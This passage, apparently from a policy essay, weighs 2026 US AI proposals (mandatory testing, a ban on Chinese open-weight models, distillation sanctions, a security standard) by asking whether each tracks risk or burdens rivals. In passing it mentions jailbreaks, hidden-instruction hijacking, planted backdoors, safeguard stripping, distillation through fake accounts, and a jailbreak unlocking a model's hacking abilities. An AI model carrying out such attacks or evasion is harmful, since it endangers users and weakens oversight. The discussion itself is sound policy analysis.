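Under the test of alternatives, another rule must provide the government's chosen level of protection with a lighter burden. Canada's "controlled use" was less burdensome but did not provide that protection. Since a government may choose its own level of protection, it can defeat almost any alternative by aiming for no risk at all. The best check is whether it demands the same level of protection when local producers cause the danger. France permitted substitute fibres that might carry some risk, but they were less dangerous than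 asbestos. Congress said it wanted to protect young people from flavours that make smoking easier, but it exempted menthol, the most popular flavour.

Which side has the burden of proof can matter as much as the test. Indonesia had to prove that a less restrictive measure would work as well as the clove ban, and in Hunt the state had to prove that no suitable alternative existed. Both failed. When neither side has much evidence, the side with the burden will usually lose. Anyone who uses these tests in an argument outside court should therefore decide in advance which side has to produce the evidence.

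### What the tests leave out

These judges were reviewing governments, not the companies that lobbied them. The Supreme Court gave Minnesota the benefit of the doubt because elected legislators, not judges, are supposed to settle debatable questions of policy. A company that drafts a rule isn't owed the same deference. A law based on its draft might survive under the "at least debatable" standard even if most of the evidence were against it, so a court's approval is weak evidence that legislators should have accepted the draft.

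The tests also protect outsiders, who may not be the proposer's rivals. WTO law compares imports with domestic products, and the Court said in Exxon that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, "not particular interstate firms". A company could often hurt a competitor in its own state without discriminating against anyone from outside. To judge a rule that one company proposes and another has to bear, one has to compare the proposer with its rivals instead of comparing insiders with outsiders. The same reasoning applies, but no court has to strike down a rule that fails this revised test.

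Legal remedies are slow too. Indonesia waited about two and a half years after the clove ban took effect for a final ruling, and Mexico's case lasted more than six years after its first victory on appeal. WTO panels assess whether a rule was lawful on the date the panel was established. A company that loses its customers while a case is pending gains little from a ruling that the rule should have been different. In a fast-moving industry, the disputed products might be obsolete before the case ends.

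All the tests also require some idea of how large the risk is. The asbestos panel could consult decades of medical research, and observers on fishing boats could count dead dolphins. The Appellate Body lets regulators describe a risk without quantifying it, which helps those acting on early warnings but also those looking for an excuse, since they can find a qualified scientist to support many positions. If nobody has measured the danger, neither critics nor defenders of a rule can show how well it is calibrated. They can still check whether the rule treats uncertainty consistently. If it restricts competitors because their products might be dangerous, it should restrict the proposer's products when the evidence about them is equally thin.

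## Which 2026 proposals follow the risk, and which follow the rival?

Legislators can adapt the courts' tests to AI by comparing the proposer with its rivals. Six questions cover most of what they need to know:

1. What triggers the rule, a property of the model or the identity of its maker?
2. Does the proposer have the same duty at the same level of risk?
3. Can a burdened rival comply by becoming safer?
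4. Does the rule leave out equal risks or catch harmless rivals?
5. Would a lighter rule do as much?
6. Who measures the risk, and does the burden lift when the risk falls?

None of these questions requires evidence about motive. They can be applied to four ideas from the American debate of 2026: mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, a ban on US firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, sanctions for industrial-scale distillation, and a minimum security standard for all frontier developers. Testing, the ban and the sanctions would each place some burden on Chinese open-weight developers, so the cost-incidence test gives the same answer for all three.

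### Mandatory testing

Under Anthropic's testing proposal, a developer's size and computing power determine whether it has to test, and the results determine whether it faces consequences. Anthropic would have to take the same tests. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of the safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue developers that didn't comply. Axios reported that OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Enforcement has also already disrupted Anthropic's own service. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of its models in June, the company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

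A rival that fails a test can comply by making its model safer, for instance by filtering the training data, though this is harder for open-weight developers. The rule would not cover dangerous models from small companies or from companies that American law can't reach.

In the summer of 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. This proposal is weakest on who measures the risk. Axios pointed out that the US did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models, and the proposal would have little effect until someone writes them.

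Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, proposes safety tests for AI models. Any model that passed would count as safe, whether open or closed, American or foreign. The tests would cover jailbreaks, hijacking through hidden instructions, planted backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The result of the last test would depend partly on which governments the US regards as adversaries, so an American model that presented Washington's positions as settled fact would pass it.

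The essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That may be right overall, since many of them have weak safeguards, but CAISI's attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks all failed. Anyone who expects particular companies to fail a standard they are writing should have to justify each item in it separately.

A tester could also favour some developers without changing the standard. According to a Just Security article, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. If developers had to wait for their results before releasing a model, a delay like that could erase most of their lead over competitors. A testing law should therefore set a deadline for the tester too.

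A voluntary standard would be lighter. Just Security expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt one first and government buyers to follow, and estimates that CAISI could run regular evaluations on $60 million a year. This would put some pressure on developers who want American business customers, but less on a developer that doesn't care about those customers or would rather lose some of them than publish a bad result.

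### A ban on Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, some US officials were considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. The ban would depend on where the developer is located, so an American company with an equally dangerous model would have no duty under it.

Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the statement Anthropic published that month. He worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but he argued that a ban would do nothing about this because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He worries more that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote that whether American businesses use Chinese models is irrelevant to that danger, and that the most dangerous model might be one China trains in secret for its army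 and security services. He acknowledged that the ban would protect US AI companies from competition, so his argument goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, although he was also answering people who had accused the company of wanting the ban.

An attack in South Korea illustrates his point about misuse. In autumn 2026, hackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In their joint report on Chinese models, the committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party treat the case as a warning to America. But a rule about which models American companies may use wouldn't have stopped this attacker and wouldn't stop a similar one from attacking an American bank.

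Oddly, the ban would also have imposed a more direct cost on Airbnb than on Alibaba, the Chinese developer whose models it uses. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, and its AI assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba would therefore have lost no sales to Airbnb, though it might have lost influence and future customers. Airbnb would have had to pay for a replacement, and the companies that sell closed models would have been among the likely suppliers.

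### The security case for a ban

Amodei's argument is about people who use a model to attack others. It leaves out a large part of the security case, the danger that a model harms the honest business that uses it.

Just Security says that Chinese models have had significant vulnerabilities, including a tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It cites a study by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request involved topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of programs normally had such a flaw, up to 30% would have one after such a request. These flaws are a problem even if nobody planned them. Code written for a start-up can end up with a defence contractor, and two major coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Z.ai's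 models.

A downloaded Chinese model may also expose users to state influence, through answers that deny the Tiananmen Square massacre happened or present Beijing's territorial claims as fact. Just Security reports that CAISI has found each new model more closely aligned with Beijing's positions. The House committees add that American companies may come to depend on Chinese models as they once did on cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

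The committees also stress that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars. That is a good reason to worry about the model, but it doesn't justify banning Airbnb from using Qwen, because the ban wouldn't restrain the people who strip out safeguards. The problem also isn't limited to Chinese models. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October, and users can modify its weights too. A ban based on removable safeguards would have to cover Beam once it was capable enough to be dangerous.

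Hidden flaws are a better reason for a ban, because a ban would at least protect companies that might otherwise install the flawed models. But CrowdStrike found its flaw by testing the model, and a flaw that testers can find is a reason to test every model, whoever made it. A rule based on a model's origin is justified only if there is a danger that tests miss. The House committees do warn that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect.

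Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Chinese models and 1% of other models contain a planted flaw, and that tests find 60% of these flaws. About 2.1% of the Chinese models that pass and 0.4% of the others that pass would still have a flaw, so a model's origin would still help predict whether it has one. If tests found 98% of the flaws, the figures would drop to about 0.1% and 0.02%. The Chinese models would still be about five times as likely to have a flaw, but a holiday rental company could reasonably ignore the difference, while a power grid operator might not. The case for an origin rule is strongest where tests miss many flaws and a failure would do great harm.

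The US government has judged a product by its maker's country before. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. That reasoning fits DeepSeek's online service better than it fits downloaded weights. Antivirus software has privileged access to users' computers and keeps receiving updates, whereas weights don't change once downloaded, and Just Security accepts that a company running them on American hardware sends no data to China. A developer could have hidden something in the weights before publishing them, though, so the precedent partly applies.

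The argument about dependence has little to do with whether a model is safe. Stout calls it a trade complaint and doubts it is a good one, because predatory pricing usually works only if the seller can raise prices later, and it is hard to see how a laboratory that gives its models away could do so. Licensing might be one way. According to Just Security, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Companies could still switch to older models with more generous licences, so the threat seems real but limited. The committees fear that users will have to pay for a replacement later, but a ban would force every user to pay for one now.

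A ban on ordinary business use of Chinese models does badly on most of the six questions. It would catch a small Qwen model that summarises customer complaints but not a French or American model with worse safeguards. A Chinese developer's model would still be illegal even if the developer fixed every known flaw. Just Security takes the security risks very seriously but opposes a rushed ban, because it would look arbitrary without published evidence. It favours testing the models first and then restricting particular developers or uses.

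A general ban might not survive in court either. Stout notes that the emergency powers statute a president might use exempts informational materials. He adds that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. He expects restrictions on services and transactions to have a better chance than a ban on a free file.

### What the government did instead

By mid-October 2026, the US had not banned commercial use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). The government had mostly restricted what its own agencies could use.

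The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July, but the government didn't publish it until October. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, though agencies can ask for exceptions.

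Several bills would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models from any "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies. By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved that bill and the full House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

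These measures are easier to defend than a general ban, because the government is choosing what to run on its own systems, where a hidden flaw could do unusual harm. They would not affect Airbnb. To stop companies from renaming a banned model, Section 1651 would also cover models substantially derived from a restricted one, including by retraining or distillation. But as Zhou describes the provision, it would also exclude an American contractor that had retrained Qwen, found its flaws and removed them. A waiver for derived models that pass a demanding test would let that contractor comply by making its model safer.

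Congress has also considered a much lighter approach, a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, September 2026). In November, the two House committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Although these committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment, they aimed their proposed ban at the most sensitive uses.

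The Commerce Department took a harder line on computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences intended to restrict Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects losing this access entirely would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. This rule, too, depends on the customer's nationality, so it would slow careful and careless Chinese developers equally.

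### Sanctions for distillation

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model at industrial scale. According to Stout, Kratsios said Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and export-controlled Nvidia servers that it accessed through Thailand. Within hours, Bessent warned that the government might impose sanctions or put companies on the Entity List. American firms often need a licence to supply companies on that list.

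In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It repeats the allegation about Kimi K3, makes similar allegations against DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

In February, Anthropic had itself accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of together conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million (about a fifth) and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*. These figures make the later allegation against Moonshot more plausible,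 but they predate Kimi K3 by five months, so they aren't evidence of how Moonshot built that model. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

People who want sanctions usually claim both that Chinese companies used fraud to take something valuable from American ones (the property claim) and that they copied dangerous capabilities without the safeguards (the safety claim).

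The property claim doesn't depend on whether the copy is dangerous. Anthropic would have the same complaint if Moonshot used thousands of fake accounts to train a model that only wrote poetry. The joint advisory is mainly about property and competition, with an emphasis on proprietary capabilities, lower costs and the threat to American technological leadership.

The safety claim is about the copied model, and testers can check it. Distillation doesn't force a developer to leave safeguards out. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even though the agencies list Z.ai among the distillers. A developer that trained an equally capable model from scratch and published it with no safeguards would create the same danger. So the safety claim, if true, supports a rule against releasing dangerous models without safeguards, whether or not they were distilled.

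A better safety argument for targeting distillation is that it speeds up the spread of dangerous abilities. Amodei says it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, and defenders use that gap to repair software. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and Entity List sanctions, arguing that they would give the US more time to develop its own models safely. She opens with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but American models caused that breach, and sanctions on Chinese companies would require nothing of OpenAI. Extra time makes American models safer only if their developers spend it on safety, so her argument also needs a rule requiring them to do so.

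Sanctions for distillation would depend on what a company did, which is fairer than basing them on where it is. The same prohibition could in principle apply to an American company that used fake accounts to copy Claude. But sanctions and Entity List designations are mainly used against foreign companies, and an American offender would more likely face a lawsuit.

It is also hard to separate illicit distillation from ordinary practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and widely used, and that developers routinely distil their own models. The advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, among the models that Moonshot distilled. According to PPC Land's summary, the July letter in defence of open weights warned against confusing ordinary methods with misappropriation. Advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict models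 that companies had developed independently. A rule limited to fraud, such as fake accounts and disguised locations, would avoid much of this problem.

A rule against distillation is reasonable as a property rule but not as a safety rule, because a developer could comply by giving up distillation without making its existing model any safer. It could even publish a dangerous model without breaking the rule, while a developer that distilled Claude would break it despite adding excellent safeguards.

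### Could the laboratories stop it themselves?

Stout argues that the company whose model is being copied can prevent the copying most easily. It sees new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator does, and security researchers have documented this kind of attack since at least 2016. If Moonshot did what the government alleges, he writes, that was "a failure of API security", not a leak caused by open weights. Restricting open models while tolerating such failures would shield incumbents from the competition that their own poor security allows. They would have less reason to fix it, and the public would bear the remaining risk.

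Anthropic answers, in a footnote that PPC Land describes, that it can often identify the accounts only after much of the distillation has happened. The companies keep creating fake accounts, and no developer can solve the problem alone.

Events in the autumn gave Stout's argument some support. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in ways that exposed Claude's reasoning, introduced a new detection system, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. According to Zhou, the company reported that these and other measures had cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. In November, an anonymous source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Chip restrictions threatened to delay the model further, but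 the technical defences seem to have slowed at least one rival without any sanctions for distillation. Even David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

Sanctions may also be less powerful than they sound. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. Stout explains that a listing restricts exports to the company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading a model it gives away.

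Anthropic acknowledged that technical defences would also reduce its revenue and might disrupt legitimate customers. It warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar defences. The three security agencies want American developers to detect distillation, share intelligence about it, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If distillers can evade these defences by switching to one careless provider, there is a case for making the defences compulsory.

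### A minimum security standard

A minimum security standard would require companies to follow Stout's advice to "harden the laboratories", although he expects them to improve faster than legislators can act. Parts of one already exist in RAND's security levels, the EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's framework. A full standard would require developers to protect unpublished weights from theft, keep models inside their test environments and stop mass extraction through APIs. Stopping extraction matters because a company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value through 24,000 fake accounts.

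The strictest duties should apply to the developers with the most dangerous models, currently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They could comply by improving their security.

Smaller closed developers could still complain that the same security costs take a larger share of their revenue. The expense would be justified if a small company's model were as dangerous in a thief's hands as a large one's, but not if anyone could already download a better model. The EU's exemption for such cases is worth copying.

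Security is hard to measure. A regulator can hire professional attackers, but it can't publish everything they find without helping real attackers, so rivals have to trust that it tested every company equally hard. It could publish the security level each company reached and how much effort the hired attackers put in, without revealing the weaknesses.

### When the answers conflict

The security standard does well on nearly every question, but it needs to be paired with a rule on dangerous releases. Without that rule, the standard could make the world less safe, because a developer could escape the burden by publishing its model's weights, which would raise the risk of misuse.

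Banning models by their developer's country is normally a sign of favouritism. But the country is part of the risk if its government can compel the developer to hide something that tests won't find. This supports keeping untrusted models out of military systems and power grids. It doesn't support banning a country's models for weak safeguards, because testers can measure those in any model.

A testing requirement treats developers equally on paper, but an American law can't easily reach a Chinese company. Legislators could reduce that inequality by requiring American hosts to use only models that had passed the tests, wherever they came from. Hosts currently seem to check little. Just Security found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. Microsoft now says it hasn't evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese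 open-weight ones. A requirement on hosts would not stop a criminal with a private copy, but unlike a ban, it would leave Moonshot a way into the American market.

Legislators also need to ask who would benefit from a "lighter" rule. Defences against distillation spare Chinese companies a sanction but burden American developers and their honest customers. If the aim is to protect property, it is normal to expect owners to take reasonable precautions, though failing to take them does not excuse the theft. If the aim is safety, the public should care mainly about which measure reduces the danger with the least total burden. A proposer who switches between the two aims can make sanctions look necessary under either, so legislators should ask the proposer to choose one before they compare the alternatives.

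| Question | Testing of all capable models | Ban on Chinese open weights | Sanctions for distillation | Security standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | Developer's size, then test results | Developer's country | Developer's conduct | Having a dangerous model to protect |
| Same duty for the proposer? | Yes | No | In principle, but sanctions mainly reach foreign companies | Yes, and often a heavier one |
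| Can a rival comply by becoming safer? | Yes, though it is harder with open weights | No | No, only by stopping | Yes |
| Equal risks left out, or harmless rivals caught? | Leaves out small developers and many foreign ones | Both | Leaves out dangerous models built without distillation, and may catch harmless ones | Leaves out published weights, and may catch harmless closed models |
| Would a lighter rule do as much? | Only in part | Probably, with tests and limits on sensitive uses | Possibly, with better API security | Probably not |
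| Who measures the risk? | Independent evaluators or an agency | Nobody has to | Mainly the companies that were copied and US agencies | Professional attackers hired by a regulator |
| Does the burden lift when the risk falls? | Yes, after a new test | No | Only if officials decide to lift it | Yes, but also when a developer publishes the weights |

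## Can a rule fit a real risk and still be aimed at rivals?

A company can choose whether to campaign for a rule on dangerous releases or a rule on security, which address different dangers. It could draft a rule that precisely targets the misuse of open weights and still gain an advantage, because its own risks remain unregulated. The six questions could miss this, since they examine one rule at a time.

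Suppose Fern, a closed developer, has 1 point of risk from misuse of its released models and 8 points from the escape or theft of models it keeps to itself. Gorse, an open-weight developer, has 8 points of misuse risk and 1 point of escape or theft risk. Fern proposes a rule that charges every developer $1 million a year for each point of misuse risk, so Fern pays $1 million and Gorse pays $8 million. The charge is exactly proportional to misuse risk, and a closed developer with 8 points of it would pay as much as Gorse. But Fern and Gorse each pose 9 points of risk in total, and the rule charges Gorse for 8 of them and Fern for only 1.

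The remedy is to add up everything Fern supports. If Fern also backs an equally strict rule on escape and theft, each developer pays $9 million. If that second rule is half as strict, Fern pays $5 million and Gorse pays $8.5 million. A critic therefore has to compare how strict the rules are as well as what they cover, because a company can support a rule on its own risks while making sure the rule is weak.

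AI policy experts see agenda-setting as a common way for companies to gain influence. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the US. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in nine. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fern's rule on misuse would be an example of the last kind. The interviews are evidence of what informed people fear, but they don't measure how often it happens.

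A gap in a company's proposals may also have an innocent explanation. The company may understand one danger best, or legislators may be dealing with the problem in stages, as Minnesota said it was doing with milk containers. Campaigning against a rule on internal models is stronger evidence of a company's motives than never having proposed one, because campaigning is a deliberate choice, while a company that hasn't proposed a rule may not have got round to it.

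### From the June framework to the October draft

Anthropic does fairly well on its choice of risks. Its June framework covers loss of control and automated AI research, risks that come mainly from the most capable developers, including Anthropic. A developer would have to tell the government within 15 days if someone stole its model weights, and fines would rise with its global revenue. Anthropic also says it has supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's Code of Practice, whose security duty falls mainly on the leading developers.

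The June framework left enforcement open, but a later document gave a better idea of what Anthropic would accept. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

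Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The main differences concern who checks the models and who can stop them:

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Licensing and random assignment are among the options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence |
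| Who can stop a model | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| State laws on frontier AI | Survive unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Largely overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Largely overridden |

Under the October draft, the court would not have to defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected that unlicensed evaluators would compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's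 own framework had warned about such "evaluator shopping" four months earlier.

These are serious weaknesses, but they don't fit the theory that Anthropic wants to hurt its rivals. Commerce would have had as much trouble blocking a dangerous open-weight model as blocking Claude. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape and automated AI research, all important risks for Anthropic. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect large developers from the government. That would be the weak regulation that Wei and colleagues' experts feared, whereas David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking rules so strict that only it can easily comply.

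Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could, for instance, set standards for evaluators. He said the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He wanted protection against abuse of the power to block models but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

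Mowshowitz thought this missed the main problem. Cimino had compared the blocking power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

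Dario Amodei gave his own account in an early December statement, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and overriding too much state law. He said he hadn't read the draft because the company wasn't seriously trying to pass it. In 2024, by contrast, he had spent hours a day for several weeks on California's SB 1047.

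If so, the draft is weaker evidence about Amodei's own intentions, but it is still good evidence about Anthropic, because congressional offices could have copied the text into a law whether or not he had read it.

Amodei also defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency that can block models as it pleases may become lax about what it approves, and that having to justify its decisions makes it more rigorous. This is plausible if the agency has to justify its approvals as well as its refusals. But under the October draft, Commerce would have had to go to court only if it wanted to block a model, so an overworked official could avoid that effort by doing nothing.

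Amodei promised that Anthropic would support legislation in line with the five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and control over the pace of frontier development. Most of these would burden the leading developers. The timing makes the promise somewhat less impressive, because Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January and, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), could push through an AI bill. A company that expects stricter rules anyway gives up less by endorsing them. Anthropic's response to actual bills in 2027 will be better evidence.

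### Do Anthropic's proposals slow down the leaders?

In August, Amodei claimed that Anthropic's proposals slow down the leaders and help their challengers. He cited the exemptions for smaller companies in California's SB 53 and SB 1047, lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and the idea of slowing only the very best models while others catch up.

The exemptions exist, though he overstated one of them. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The exemptions also do Anthropic little competitive harm, because small start-ups don't threaten it and most competitors that could take its customers are large enough for the rules to cover.

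A $5 million audit would not slow Anthropic down either, but delaying its releases would. In June, President Trump created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. If such a scheme were compulsory and delayed only the leaders by a month, challengers four to seven months behind would close between a seventh and a quarter of the gap. Amodei's support for testing before release is therefore better evidence for his claim than the exemptions are.

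The claim is weaker for open-weight developers who have nearly caught up. Amodei supports testing their models too once they approach the frontier, and they would find the tests harder to pass. Helping challengers can also conflict with matching the test to the risk. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier when it came close to Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but the delay did not make it less dangerous. A lighter test would have helped Z.ai but might have missed the danger, while a test with a fixed standard would have matched the risk without favouring Z.ai.

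The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If the rule mainly protected the leading companies from newcomers, Google and OpenAI should have wanted it too, so the split is some evidence against that theory of capture. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over those two companies, because it already has embedded evaluators and would have less to change. The split doesn't rule out that kind of capture, and Salop and Scheffman's model also applies to competition among large firms.

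Sacks rejects the whole approach, arguing that a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. In his view, frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is somewhat weak, since inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like and a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars to open. A long wait for approval could also ruin a newcomer with one product while only inconveniencing Google.

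Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but blames the enormous cost of computing. If he is right, leaving the industry unregulated wouldn't spread the power very widely. Sacks can reply that an agency able to stop any model would concentrate political power as well as economic power. His objection holds even if Anthropic has no selfish motive and the agency treats every company alike.

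### When the restrictions fell on Anthropic

The government had already shown how such a power might work. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own employees who weren't US citizens, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

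Anthropic argued that the jailbreak behind the order unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities in only one instance, and that it had drawn similar abilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government hadn't restricted. If that is correct, the order treated Anthropic unfairly compared with developers whose models carried equal risk. Some observers suspected the order was punishment, since Anthropic had recently fought the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

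Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. So the burden lifted after the company acted on the risk, as it should under a risk-targeted rule, but another developer could learn little from these terms about how strong its own safeguards had to be. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

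Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a Financial Times analysis of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements that year. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The word count doesn't establish that the warnings caused the order. But if Anthropic meant its warnings to burden only its rivals, they failed, because the order burdened Anthropic itself.

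The episode is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem. Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Commerce instead used powers it already had, and Anthropic objected. LawAI similarly thought the incident showed the need for a lawful and open federal process. It considered the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far, but opposed passing it without changes.

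Anthropic's later requests are more revealing, because by then it knew that a blocking power could be used against it. It kept calling for mandatory testing in July and proposed limits on the pace of frontier AI in November, which a company concerned only with protecting itself would have had good reason to avoid. In between, it circulated the draft that made blocking difficult. Hashim thinks Anthropic was using that draft to protect itself from a capricious government. The draft might not have prevented a repeat of June, since Cimino said it left export controls in place.

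### Who supplies the evidence?

A company that gains from a rule may also supply much of the evidence for it. It can slant that evidence without lying, by running many tests on a rival's model and publishing only the most alarming results.

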